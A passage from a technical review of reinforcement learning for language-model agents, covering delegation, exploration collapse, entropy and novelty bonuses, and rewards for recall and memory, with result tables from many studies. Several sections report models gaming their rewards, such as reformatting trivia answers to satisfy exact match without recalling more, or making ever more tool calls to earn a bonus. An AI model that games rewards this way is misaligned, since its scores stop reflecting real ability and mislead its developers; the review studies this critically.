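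They compared four versions on BrowseComp, a test of questions that require long web searches. All the reinforcement learning runs began from the same model, which had already learned by imitation to delegate. The third column counts the steps that must happen one after another, which are the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each round of delegation. The speedup is the total number of steps divided by that count.

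| Training | Correct | Steps in sequence | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.5% | 403 | 1.35 |
| Reinforcement learning of the main agent only | 70.4% | 422 | 1.42 |
| Both roles, same advantage for every report | 71.0% | 323 | 1.39 |
| Both roles, advantages filtered by label | 73.5% | 244 | 1.71 |

The full method cut sequential steps by about 40% compared with imitation alone. It raised accuracy by only 1 point, which is within the margin of error for a test of 1,266 questions. Training only the main agent keeps the sub-agents frozen, as Kimi's approach does, but this variant lacked Kimi's added rewards, so its lower accuracy is not evidence against those rewards.

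This system learns from outcomes alone only in a limited sense, because the model that labels the reports is given the correct answer, the sub-agent's instructions and the evidence the sub-agent found. It therefore provides much more detail than the final result. Without this help, the version in the third row was 1.5 points less accurate than imitation, and the share of reports labelled helpful fell from 27% to 21%.

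None of the four versions stopped delegating, even without a bonus for it. The imitation stage probably helped, because after it the model delegated often enough for reinforcement learning to compare good assignments with bad ones. Kimi's parallel reward may matter most for an agent that rarely delegates at the start, but neither team tested its method both on such an agent and on one that already delegates often.

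## Experiments on exploration

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the behaviors an agent tries, so an agent that settles on a few too early may never find better ones. Researchers have tried to prevent this by teaching the agent about its environment first, changing the rewards or the update rule, and returning to an earlier checkpoint when training stalls.

### Learning how the environment works

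In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Sokoban, Frozen Lake and 4 × 4 Sudoku. The table gives pass@1 (the success rate with a single attempt) and pass@8 for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Game and measure | Untrained | PPO | PPO, states described in words | PPO, states in words and prediction reward | SPA |
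|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, pass@1 | 16.3% | 25.6% | 52.7% | 44.5% | 59.8% |
| Sokoban, pass@8 | 47.3% | 34.0% | 53.9% | 50.0% | 69.5% |
| Frozen Lake, pass@1 | 17.2% | 22.1% | 27.6% | 37.7% | 70.9% |
| Frozen Lake, pass@8 | 49.2% | 30.7% | 34.8% | 43.0% | 75.0% |
| Sudoku, pass@1 | 1.6% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 0.0% | 59.6% |
| Sudoku, pass@8 | 11.3% | 0.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 94.9% |

With ordinary PPO, pass@8 fell in all three games, although pass@1 rose in two of them. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Before training, an agent has a 30% chance of solving each of 50 puzzles and no chance on another 50. Its pass@1 is 15%, and its pass@8 is 0.5 × (1 − 0.7^8), or about 47%. After training, it solves 34 of the puzzles 75% of the time and never solves the rest. Pass@1 rises to 25.5%, but pass@8 falls to 34%. The agent is now better for someone who needs an answer in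 one attempt, but worse for further training, because 16 puzzles that it used to solve sometimes no longer produce any successes to learn from.

Pass@8 fell on Frozen Lake for all four models that Chen and colleagues trained, but on Sokoban it rose from 25.8% to 35.9% for a smaller Qwen model and from 33.2% to 39.8% for a Llama model. Each result comes from a single run.

On household tasks and a simulated web shop, pass@8 rose during training. Chen and colleagues think the difference comes from how familiar the text is to the model. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the text. The model receives a Sokoban board as a grid of symbols with seven possible values per cell, so guessing evenly among them would give a perplexity of 7. The model's perplexity was 163.9. Adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets lowered it to 19.6. On the household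 and shopping tasks, which use ordinary English, perplexity was between 6 and 12.

The SPA method adds a stage before reinforcement learning. The model plays the game and writes down the current state, a plan and the state it expects next. The software replaces both state descriptions with the true states, and the model learns to reproduce the corrected transcripts. This stage lowered the model's Sokoban pass@1 to 8.3%, but PPO then raised it to 59.8%. When the model learned from its own uncorrected descriptions, it reached only 39.2%, less than with PPO and coordinates alone.

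Chen and colleagues also tested reward shaping as an alternative to SPA. During PPO, the model earned extra reward for describing and predicting states correctly. This did worse than SPA in every game, and worse than no extra reward on Sokoban and Sudoku. They suggest that the extra reward interfered with the reward for solving the puzzle. However, they reimplemented the shaping method, VAGEN, and may not have found its best settings. On Sokoban, the smallest model did almost as well with shaping (33.3%) as with SPA (36.7%).

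SPA also needs a simulator that reveals the true state, and what agents learned with it was specific to the game they trained on. An agent trained on Sokoban scored 15.9% on Frozen Lake, compared with 17.2% for the untrained model.

### Rewarding discovery

Pass@k measures exploration only indirectly, through success. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured it directly by giving agents up to 100 steps in a simulated environment without a task. They scored each agent by the share of checkpoints it discovered from a prepared list, which included locations, objects and possible actions.

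Ordinary GRPO training on tasks reduced average coverage from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B. Some of this decline came from stopping early. Qwen2.5-7B explored for an average of 37 to 63 steps before training, depending on the environment, and for 7 to 12 afterwards. It may have learned to finish quickly, which is useful when there is a task. Early stopping doesn't explain the whole decline, because in the household environment Qwen3-4B took more steps after training than before (35.5 compared with 19.2) but found slightly fewer checkpoints.

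Ye and colleagues then added one exploration rollout to the training for every five task rollouts. The reward for exploring was the share of checkpoints found. Average task success was 70.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 77.2% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 68.4% and 73.9% after training on tasks alone. Letting the agents explore and write a summary before each task raised success further, to 73.1% and 79.5%.

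Agents trained only on tasks did slightly worse when they explored first, probably because their summaries contained little useful information. Even the better explorer's notes lowered another model's success when the explorer had only ten steps to gather them. The main obstacle to wider use is the need for a list of checkpoints, which is much easier to write for a simulated house than for the open web.

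### Changing the update or the sampling

Several methods try to preserve variety in an agent's actions without a list of things to discover. The oldest is the entropy bonus, which adds a small multiple of the policy's entropy to the quantity that training maximises. It raised the accuracy of the visual agent described earlier by 3.7 points, but it rewards useless variety as much as useful variety. An agent has 1 bit of entropy whether it chooses evenly between two sensible searches or between a sensible search and a garbled one.

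Tools make this worse because unfamiliar tool output already makes the model uncertain, and this uncertainty can keep growing over several turns, as the Youtu-Agent Team at Tencent points out in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025). Training that pushes entropy higher may then make the agent produce nonsense. In the search agents that Deng and colleagues studied, entropy was rising when the agents began to write random tokens.

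Raising the upper clipping limit lets the probability of rare actions grow faster. With the usual limit of 20% growth per batch, a rewarded token needs about 22 batches to go from a probability of 1% to 50%. A limit of 28% reduces this to 16. The limit doesn't constrain a token that already has a probability of 90%, because a 20% increase would take it past 100%.

The Youtu-Agent Team's baseline, Dr.BoT, uses the 28% limit and keeps the lower limit at 20%. It also drops the KL penalty and the division by the group's standard deviation, so its results do not show how much the looser limit contributes. Looser clipping can help a rare action only after the action has appeared in a rollout with a positive advantage, and it helps irrelevant rare tokens in that rollout just as much.

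Another method, ARPO, branches when the model is uncertain. If the model's entropy is high after a tool result, ARPO samples several continuations from that point instead of restarting the task. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ARPO with GRPO on five sets of mathematics and factual questions. ARPO averaged 37.9% and GRPO 38.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, while with Llama-3.1-8B the averages were 37.4% and 36.4%. Branching is useful only if the agent is uncertain at a point where a different choice would matter. The extra branches waste computation if the agent is only unsure how to word a sentence.

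A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching something new. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a search agent an extra reward of 0.1 when its combination of retrieved passages had not yet appeared in the current training batch. They tested the agent on 100 questions that needed two linked searches, with 64 attempts at each. It solved four questions that the untrained model never solved and failed on three that the untrained model solved. The agent trained without the bonus gained five questions and lost one.

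These differences are too small to show that the bonus did harm, but they give no reason to use it. The bonus rewarded unfamiliar passages whether or not they helped with the question. As calculated earlier, GRPO's normalisation can also make a bonus of 0.1 count as much as a correct answer when every rollout in the group is wrong. Because the software checked for novelty only within a batch, the agent could earn the bonus again by repeating the same search in the next batch.

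### Imitating past successes as a tool bonus fades

The Youtu-Agent Team's main method, SPEAR, encourages tool use early in training and imitation of successful rollouts later. The team developed it after two failures in training Qwen2.5-32B to solve competition mathematics with a code interpreter. At the start, about a quarter of the model's tool calls failed, often because its code didn't import a needed module or print a result. Without a bonus for tool calls, the model soon stopped writing code and reasoned in text. With a constant bonus, it made more and more calls, until some replies exceeded 16,000 tokens and contained no answer the grader could read.

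SPEAR gives 0.1 for each valid round of tool calls, up to a total of 1, and multiplies this bonus by a weight that falls smoothly from 1 to 0, for example over 200 steps. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Even at the start, when the bonus has full weight, a wrong answer after ten valid rounds scores 0, less than a correct answer with no calls. But when every answer in a group is wrong, the update still favours rollouts with more valid rounds, up to the cap. SPEAR reduces this effect by not dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps small differences in the bonus small.

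The software stores rollouts that did better than their group and trains the model on them again. Their weight rises from 0 to 1 during training. With ordinary self-imitation from the beginning, entropy fell almost to zero and accuracy stalled. Early on, the agent had few successes to copy, and most were on easy problems.

Stored successes also lose influence as the agent improves. SPEAR recalculates the advantage of an old rollout as its reward minus the median of recent group averages. A rollout with a reward of 1 gets an advantage of 1.4 when that median is −0.4, but 0.4 when the median is 0.6. SPEAR also excludes some tokens with unusually high probability and advantage from the imitation update, since reinforcing them would reduce variety fastest.

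Compared with GRPO, SPEAR raised success by up to 16.1 points on household tasks and up to 20.7 points in the web shop. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, it improved on Dr.BoT by up to 6.1 points. SPEAR's schedules depend on the number of training steps, not on what the agent has learned. This is a weakness because an agent that learns slowly could lose the bonus before its tool use starts to improve its results.

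### Rewarding calls that reduce uncertainty

Li, Wang and colleagues tried almost the opposite of an entropy bonus, using a fall in entropy as a sign of a good tool call. They did so because, in Qwen3-8B, the average entropy of the model's reasoning fell by about 0.025 per token after calls that another model judged useful and rose by about 0.019 after poor ones.

One version of the reward gives the reasoning before each tool call the score of the final answer, plus a bonus if entropy fell after the call. With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.4% on the five question sets, compared with 38.9% for GRPO, and made about four calls per question instead of two.

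The other version aims to reduce the number of calls. It multiplies the answer's score by the share of calls that lowered entropy, and the model trained with it averaged 37.8% with 1.6 calls per question. A rollout without calls keeps its full score, and a rollout that reaches the same answer with calls can at best match that score. This version therefore discourages calls that do not improve the answer, and could cause tool-use collapse in an agent that has not yet learned to use its tools well.

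Training also made the signal less reliable. On web-search tasks, poor calls lowered entropy by about 0.003 before reinforcement learning, but by 0.010 after the first version and 0.041 after the second. The model had become more certain after tool calls in general, including calls that returned nothing useful. The share of useful calls did rise, from 14.0% to 18.5% after the first version and 16.4% after the second, so the model had not simply learned to exploit the reward. Li, Wang and colleagues say they are not promoting exploration. An agent that becomes certain of a wrong answer has less reason to keep searching.

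### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A policy that has narrowed may be hard to widen again. *Long-MDR* responds to narrowing by returning to an earlier checkpoint, but only when entropy falls sharply and the average answer score stays flat over several consecutive checks. Requiring both conditions avoids interrupting an agent whose entropy is falling because it has learned something.

In the main run, training resumed from step 20 with a stronger entropy bonus and a learning rate reduced by a quarter. Entropy recovered, though returning to an earlier checkpoint can restore variety only if that checkpoint still had it. By step 25 the agent scored 42.3% on a set of research questions involving images, higher than when training continued without these changes. That test allowed 75 rounds of tool use per question, and the same checkpoint scored only 35.7% with 50 rounds, so the gain may partly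 reflect the extra rounds allowed in testing. Because the bonus and learning rate changed together, the run doesn't show which of them helped.

### A routine learned without training

An agent can also get stuck when its weights never change. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, gave Gemini 3 Flash 20 attempts at a small maze, with ten steps each. One agent used Reflexion, a method in which the model writes a reflection after each attempt and reads it before the next. It settled on a route to a reward of 40 and never found the room worth 80. An agent without any memory scored lower on average but sometimes reached that room.

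The same usually happened in three text adventure games, where the agent that wrote reflections had a higher average score but a lower maximum. Its notes described what had worked, and following them left little chance of discovering anything else. Text that an agent writes for itself can therefore cause exploration collapse without weight updates, although this experiment does not show how much it contributes when the weights are changing too.

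APEX adds a written map of milestones and what each one requires, such as getting a key before opening a door. After every few attempts, the model searches its records for options it noticed but never tried, and adds them to the map. The software tries new milestones first. For each of the others, it draws a random score around the milestone's average reward, with a wider spread if its value is uncertain, and picks the milestone with the highest score. This way, a promising but rarely tried milestone can still be picked.

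APEX had the highest final scores on all nine text games tested. In *Deephome*, it averaged 103.4 points over the last five attempts, compared with 29.6 for Reflexion and 56.8 for the next-best method. On *Ztuu*, its average fell from 29 to 5 when it could no longer add untried options, and to 1 when it chose milestones mostly by average reward with occasional random picks. The map can include only options hinted at in the records of earlier attempts, so APEX cannot find a strategy if those records contain no sign of it.

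### Measuring useful exploration

The results above make it hard to judge exploration by any one number. Chen and colleagues found that SPA agents visited fewer distinct states on Sokoban than agents trained with ordinary PPO, 25 compared with 40. But 48.0% of the SPA agents' states lay on a successful route, compared with 12.5% for PPO. They conclude that SPA made exploration more useful without increasing its amount. However, this share favours successful agents by construction, since a state counts only if some rollout through it succeeded.

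A rise in pass@8 also doesn't necessarily mean that training has added an ability. If an agent solves a task once in 100 attempts, its pass@8 on that task is about 8%. If training raises the success rate to 50%, pass@8 rises to 99.6%, even though the agent could already solve the task before training. Researchers need many more attempts from the untrained model to find out whether the ability is new.

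### New abilities or greater reliability

On single-turn mathematics problems, reinforcement learning seems mainly to increase how often a model produces solutions it could already find, as *DeepSeekMath* suggested. Earlier researchers found that models without this training caught up with trained ones, or did better, when both had many attempts. Zhai and colleagues tested whether this also holds for agents that use tools.

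One experiment compared two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained with GRPO on 200 factual questions and the other trained to imitate correct transcripts for the same questions. Some questions required two independent searches, and others required linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. For each kind, the table shows how many of 100 test questions each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

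| Questions | Untrained | Imitation | GRPO | Gained with GRPO | Lost with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two linked searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the linked searches, the GRPO agent was slightly less accurate than the untrained model with one attempt (33.5% compared with 36.3%) but more accurate with 64. This is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

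The evidence for this is thin. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Both kinds of search question together give ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. But 64 failures do not prove that a model lacks an ability. If the untrained model solves a question once in 100 attempts on average, it has a 53% chance of failing all 64.

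The GRPO agent's searches were also a little more varied, with an average of 45.5 different query sequences per question in 64 attempts, compared with 40.1 for the untrained model. Extra randomness alone could cause lower accuracy with one attempt and more successes over many. Sampling the untrained model many more times and with more randomness would test this.

The comparison with imitation is stronger. On the linked searches, the GRPO agent solved nine questions that the imitating agent never solved, while the imitating agent solved only one that the GRPO agent never did. The imitating agent had narrowed to 14.7 different query sequences per question. Both agents had trained on the same questions, so imitation seems to have removed some useful variety that reinforcement learning preserved. The transcripts came from a program that followed the dataset's supporting facts, and more varied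 examples might have preserved more of that variety.

Zhai and colleagues think training shifted the agent towards strategies the untrained model already had, without adding many new ones, which is close to the view they set out to challenge. Neither model gained much from more than two rounds of searching, so the GRPO agent had not learned to follow longer chains of searches. Making a strategy common is a practical gain if it was so rare that it never appeared in 64 attempts, whether or not one calls it a new ability.

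Results may also depend on when researchers stop training. In a Sokoban experiment by Chen and colleagues, pass@k rose for the first 400 training steps, even at k = 1,024 attempts per puzzle, and fell over the next 600.

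## Transfer tests: from recalling knowledge to verified tasks

Language models often fail to recall facts they have learned. Reinforcement learning can improve recall, which is easy to reward because software can compare each answer with a stored correct one. If better recall also helped a model write working code or use tools, developers would have an easy way to prepare it for tasks with sparse rewards.

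A model can recall facts from its original training, documents that developers later trained it to memorise, or notes and records stored outside its weights while it worked. Most studies that reward models for recall test them only on recall. A few also test them on mathematics, questions about code, or tasks whose results a program checks.

### Facts in the model's weights

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open 20-billion-parameter model, to answer trivia questions without a search tool. The model could write out its reasoning before answering. It earned a reward of 1 if its answer exactly matched a stored answer, 0.5 if it contained the stored answer among other words, and 0 otherwise, minus 0.1 if the answer tags were missing. All the training questions came from one dataset, TriviaQA.

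Ma and Hewitt scored the results in two ways. Under exact match, an answer counts only if it matches the stored wording. Under the looser score, a second model picks out the single answer that the response gives, which counts if it contains the stored answer. The table also includes a copy of the model trained to imitate the original model's correct responses.

| Question set | Exact match, before | Exact match, after | Looser score, before | Looser score, imitation | Looser score, after |
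|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% | 63.6% | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| StrategyQA (exact match only) | 71.5% | 74.5% | – | – | – |

On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 27.1 points, but the looser score rose by only 9.9. The other 17.2 points came from putting correct answers into the form that exact match accepts. The reward encouraged this because a bare correct answer received twice the reward of the same answer inside a full sentence, so the model could increase its reward without recalling anything new.

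The looser score rose by 4.2 points on Natural Questions, 2.1 on HotpotQA and 0.6 on SimpleQA, a set of unusually hard factual questions. The SimpleQA gain was not statistically significant, and imitation did almost as well there. Recall therefore transferred to other question sets, but the gains were much smaller than on the set used for training.

It is hard to tell from the model's reasoning what it learned. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the untrained model mentioned Rabindranath Tagore in its reasoning and settled on "Abdul Hamid". The trained model wrote "Rudyard Kipling" immediately. Average reasoning length on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and Ma and Hewitt found no consistent improvement in the quality of the reasoning. Training may mostly have improved the model's first guesses.

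They also tested the model on MATH, a set of competition problems, in one of the few direct tests of transfer from recall to worked problems. With the ordinary prompt, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 83.9% after trivia training. With a prompt that added "think step-by-step", it was 80.4% both before and after. The added phrase didn't help the untrained model, which suggests that the gain didn't come from learning to reason more by default. The gain may depend on some other effect of the prompt's wording, so it is weak evidence that recall training improves mathematics.

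### Recall without written reasoning

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer single-fact questions without first writing out any reasoning, and rewarded them only for correct answers. A 72-billion-parameter model graded the answers, so a correct answer in different words still counted. The researchers removed test questions about the same fact as a training question.

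Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% relative to its starting level across the three models and four question sets. The largest gains were on Natural Questions, where Llama-3.1-8B went from 30.2% to 46.4%, OLMo-2-7B from 22.8% to 36.9% and Qwen2.5-7B from 21.4% to 34.1%. Training on one question set also improved accuracy on the others, except SimpleQA.

Some of the improvement may again come from the form of the answers. When people checked 100 outputs from before training and 100 from after, they marked 56 and 64 correct, while the judge accepted 45 and 59. The judge never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected fewer right ones after training, perhaps because the answers had become clearer. Accuracy therefore rose by 14 points according to the judge and by 8 according to people. The sample is too small to correct the main results reliably, but it shows that even a tolerant judge can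 overstate a gain in recall.

Yang and colleagues then compared the models over up to 256 attempts per question. A trained model found about as many answers in one or two attempts as the untrained model did in 16 or 32. By 256 attempts, the gap had narrowed substantially. Training had mostly made the model more reliable at producing answers it could already reach, which is one of the two possibilities in the dispute over whether training adds new abilities.

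The most useful training questions were the hardest. The researchers sampled 128 answers per question from the untrained model, sorted the questions by how many answers were right, and trained separate models on subsets of equal size:

| Correct answers among 128 samples | Share of the full gain when training on this subset alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

These percentages come from separate runs, so they are not parts of one total. Questions with no correct samples made up only about 18% of the original training data.

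Even these questions can produce an occasional success during training. If the model answers a question correctly once in 500 attempts, it has a 77% chance of failing all 128 samples. The training run made eight passes over the data with five rollouts per question. Those 40 attempts give about an 8% chance of at least one success, so roughly 77 of 1,000 such questions would produce one even if the model did not improve. GRPO gives such rare successes large advantages. The average reward on these questions did start near zero and rise steadily.

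Training on SimpleQA itself barely changed accuracy, which went from 5.4% to 4.7% for Llama, from 3.6% to 4.3% for OLMo and from 4.2% to 3.9% for Qwen. Yang and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards, because the models almost never answered correctly at the start. That is probably only part of the explanation, since models trained on easier sets earned plenty of reward and did not improve much on SimpleQA either. Many of its answers may not be in the weights of models this small.

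A stricter reward produced a similar failure on Natural Questions, where training otherwise worked. Rewarding only exact wording raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.7 points, compared with 12.7 to 16.2 with the judge. Developers who reward recall therefore face a trade-off, because a strict check leaves few successes to learn from, while partial credit for loosely matching answers can raise scores by changing the form of the answers.

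### Recalled facts that help another model answer

Yang and colleagues did not test whether the recalled facts were useful for anything else. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer by rewarding a model for recalling facts that help a second model. Its method, VAKE, gives the first model a question and up to ten retrieved facts, excluding any that contain the answer. The first model adds more facts from memory. A second model, whose weights never change, reads everything and answers, and the quality of that answer determines the reward. In a later stage, the first model learns to answer directly.

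After training with VAKE on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.9% on four other question sets, compared with 29.7% for the untrained model with written reasoning and 32.5% for a model trained with ordinary GRPO. RECITE, which prompts an untrained model to recall relevant knowledge before answering, reached 38.2%, so most of the gain was available without training. With Qwen3-8B, VAKE averaged 41.4%, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model with reasoning, and beat RECITE by 4.2 points.

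Ying and colleagues also tried GRPO with a 72-billion-parameter judge and no added facts, which closely resembles the method in *Beyond Reasoning*. Their version raised Qwen2.5-7B's average only from 27.6% to 27.9%. Their training questions required several linked facts, so the large gains from direct recall may depend on training with simpler questions.

VAKE's reward is well suited to studying transfer because it is given only for facts that help solve a problem. The same design could reward a model for recalling a function's documentation if a second model then wrote a program that passed its tests. Ying and colleagues used the design only for factual questions.

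### Documents the model was trained to memorise

Researchers can rarely be sure that a model learned a particular fact during its original training. *RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this uncertainty by training models on about 170,000 news articles published after their original training data ended. A separate set of weights stores the articles, and the original weights remain available for other tasks. The model then learns by imitation to write out a relevant passage from memory before it answers. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for the right format, passage and answer.

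The reward for the passage, which Xu and colleagues call the search reward, has three parts:

- The first measures the longest stretch of text that the recalled title shares with the correct title.
- The second makes the same comparison for the body of the passage.
- The third is 1 if the passage contains, word for word, the text that supports the answer, and 0 otherwise.

If the model recalls the right title and half the passage but misses the supporting sentence, it gets full credit for the title, about half for the body and none for the supporting sentence. With a reward for the answer alone, this attempt would probably score the same as one that recalled an unrelated article.

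Qwen3-8B answered 6.8% of the English test questions before it learned the articles and 28.4% after memorisation and imitation. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only format and answers raised this to 32.2%, and adding the search reward raised it to 35.1%. The test questions were about articles that the model had memorised but had not practised recalling in the later stages. Its recall skill therefore extended beyond the articles it had practised on, at least within this collection.

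Memory did not always beat an ordinary search engine. The best search system, which used a second model to reorder the results, reached 39.5% with the 8-billion-parameter model. With a 14-billion-parameter model, *RING* scored 41.2% in English and the same search system scored 38.3%, but the search system remained ahead in Chinese. *RING* began answering in under a second, while the search system took four to five seconds.

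Xu and colleagues chose literal matching because they had seen that rewarding similar meaning could encourage plausible but incorrect passages. To use this reward, a developer must know which passage is correct, and the model can earn part of the reward even if its final answer is wrong. All the test questions were about the same news collection, so the results do not show whether rewarding recall of documents helps with other kinds of work.

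### Answering from memory instead of searching

An agent with a search engine has to decide when its own knowledge is enough. Earlier experiments with AdaSearch showed that a simple penalty for each search can make an agent search too little. *R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the number of searches across correct rollouts. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the correct rollouts with the fewest searches also earn a bonus of twice the variance in the number of searches, up to a cap.

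Suppose four correct rollouts make 1, 1, 3 and 3 searches. The variance is 1, so each rollout with a single search gets a bonus of 2, or the cap if that is lower. If all four had made two searches, the variance would be zero and no rollout would get a bonus. A wrong answer never gets one, so guessing without a search is rewarded only if the guess is right.

The method also trains the agent to remember what it finds. A second model rewrites successful rollouts as reasoning that needs no search, and the agent learns to imitate the rewritten versions that reach the right answer. The reward depends only on the final answer, so it can't catch errors in the facts that the agent recalls along the way.

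On four sets of multi-step questions, the resulting 7-billion-parameter agent made an average of 1.61 searches per question, compared with 2.30 for its predecessor, R1-Searcher, and 3.42 for *Search-R1*. Another model judged 55.2% of the new agent's answers correct, compared with 52.9% for R1-Searcher and 48.6% for *Search-R1*. The new agent scored slightly lower than R1-Searcher on word overlap with the reference answers, so the main benefit was fewer searches at about the same accuracy.

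Removing either the bonus or the memorisation made the agent slightly worse. On Bamboogle, one of the question sets, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.8% without the bonus and to 57.2% without memorisation. Each drop amounts to at most three of the 125 Bamboogle questions used. Removing memorisation had a larger effect on the harder MuSiQue set, where accuracy fell from 32.8% to 29.4%.

An agent trained this way risks relying too much on memory. After the warm-up alone, it made only 0.94 searches per question on Bamboogle and answered 45.6% correctly. During reinforcement learning, the number of searches fell slightly and then rose as the agent learned that searching helped. The bonus did not prevent this increase, but it might in an agent that has not yet learned to search well.

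Song and colleagues also tested the agent with live web search, which it had not used in training. The agent answered 76.0% of the Bamboogle questions correctly, compared with 68.8% for R1-Searcher. This is useful transfer to a new search tool, but the task was still answering factual questions.

### Finding records from earlier work

Long-running agents accumulate more text than they can read at once. Some store it in files and look it up when needed, so "recall" here means finding the right record. In *Just-in-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) reward an agent directly for recall. The agent searches and reads a store of past sessions, and its reward is the share of the relevant sessions it finds. If a question depends on four sessions and the agent finds three, its reward is 0.75, whether or not the final answer is right.

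This reward has no deduction for irrelevant sessions. Similar rewards made the chemistry agent and the agent in *ASTRA* call tools excessively, but Yan and colleagues report no such problem. Their agent was allowed 20 rounds but typically used three rounds on three of the tests and six on the fourth. It reached the limit on fewer than 5% of questions. Before reinforcement learning, it had imitated successful searches by a stronger model, which may have taught it when to stop.

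The training data covered web pages, books, conversations, news, academic papers and other long documents. Yan and colleagues then tested the agent on LongCodeQA, which asks questions about large collections of code:

| Version of the agent | Accuracy on LongCodeQA |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1% |
| After imitation | 65.7% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 75.5% |

The percentages correspond to 126, 153 and 176 correct answers out of 233. This is the clearest example here of a reward for recall helping in a new domain. The gain after imitation is too large to dismiss as noise.

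But questions about code required the same skill as questions about books and news. The agent had to find and understand relevant text, but it did not have to write or run a program. During reinforcement learning, the agent also received hints based on the correct answers, and the LongCodeQA results do not separate the effect of the hints from that of the reward.

*What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller effects from training a model to answer questions from retrieved conversation records. The study compared training on 152 questions from one benchmark, 60 from another, and all 212 together. No version improved its overall word-overlap score by more than 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about which version did best on the first benchmark, so the study does not show that mixing sources improves transfer.

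It gives another example of a reward that was too sparse. An exact-match reward produced no learning signal with groups of four, because all four answers usually failed, so the researchers replaced it with one based on word overlap. The very small training sets may also explain why the gains were so much smaller than those of Yan and colleagues.

### Notes that earn reward only through the task

Another approach gives no reward for remembering. The agent can store and reread notes, but only completing the task earns reward.

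In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a separate memory model to keep the notes. It watches another agent work, records facts and failed attempts, and decides at each step whether to send a reminder, for example that a command has already failed. This improved results without any training. On 85 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which a program checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.9% with reminders from Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 37.6% without them.

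The researchers then trained a smaller memory model, Qwen3.5-27B, on a different collection of command-line tasks called SETA. On SETA's validation tasks, the working agent averaged a reward of 0.709 alone and 0.693 with the untrained memory model, so reminders from a weak memory model seemed to do slight harm. The average was 0.720 after the memory model learned by imitation and 0.734 after reinforcement learning, although the agent solved 58 tasks in both cases.

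With the trained memory model, the working agent's success on Terminal-Bench rose from 37.6% to 41.1%, or from 32 tasks to 35. A difference this small could easily arise by chance with one attempt at each task. Wu and colleagues give no Terminal-Bench results for the untrained memory model or the one trained only by imitation, so even if the gain is real, it cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning specifically.

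In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a single agent both to do tasks and to keep notes. The tasks were shopping, repairing software, researching questions and building machine-learning models. When the conversation grew too long, the system cleared it, and the agent could carry information forward only in files. PPO used the task reward to train the agent on every token it wrote, including those in its notes.

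The 4-billion-parameter agent's average success on test tasks of these four kinds rose from 17.4% to 54.4%. Several controls suggest that the notes contributed:

- When Luo and colleagues left the agent's memory actions out of the update, average success was only 21.1%.
- When they trained a new agent that could keep just one short file for continuing its work, success was 41.8%.
- When they erased the trained agent's notes at the first point where the conversation was cleared, success fell by 14.1 points.
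- When they replaced those notes with notes from an unrelated task, it fell by 11.5 points.

The agent also came to use optional notes more often. It saved a note, read it later and used it in 8.0% of rollouts in the first quarter of training and 20.9% in the last.

Luo and colleagues tested transfer on SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software and tests check the repairs. Success rose from 7.6% to 15.8% for the 4-billion-parameter agent and from 14.8% to 27.6% for the 9-billion-parameter agent. On MLE-bench Lite, a set of machine-learning competitions, the smaller agent's rate rose from 0% to 4.5% and the larger agent's from 4.5% to 9.1%. This benchmark is small, and each increase corresponds to one extra success.

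The SWE-bench gains are large, but they show transfer to a similar task, because the training data already included thousands of software repairs. On SWE-bench, the researchers compared their agents only with models that had received no such training. An agent trained on the same repairs without optional notes might have improved almost as much. The controls that isolate the value of notes come from the original four kinds of task.

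These results support rewarding verified tasks and letting the agent learn what to remember. They do not show that rewarding recall itself would help, because Luo and colleagues did not use such a reward. Yan and colleagues used one, but tested their agent only on answering questions. A direct comparison would train two copies of the same agent, one rewarded for recall and the other for verified tasks, and test both on the same software repairs.

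### How far training carries in other experiments

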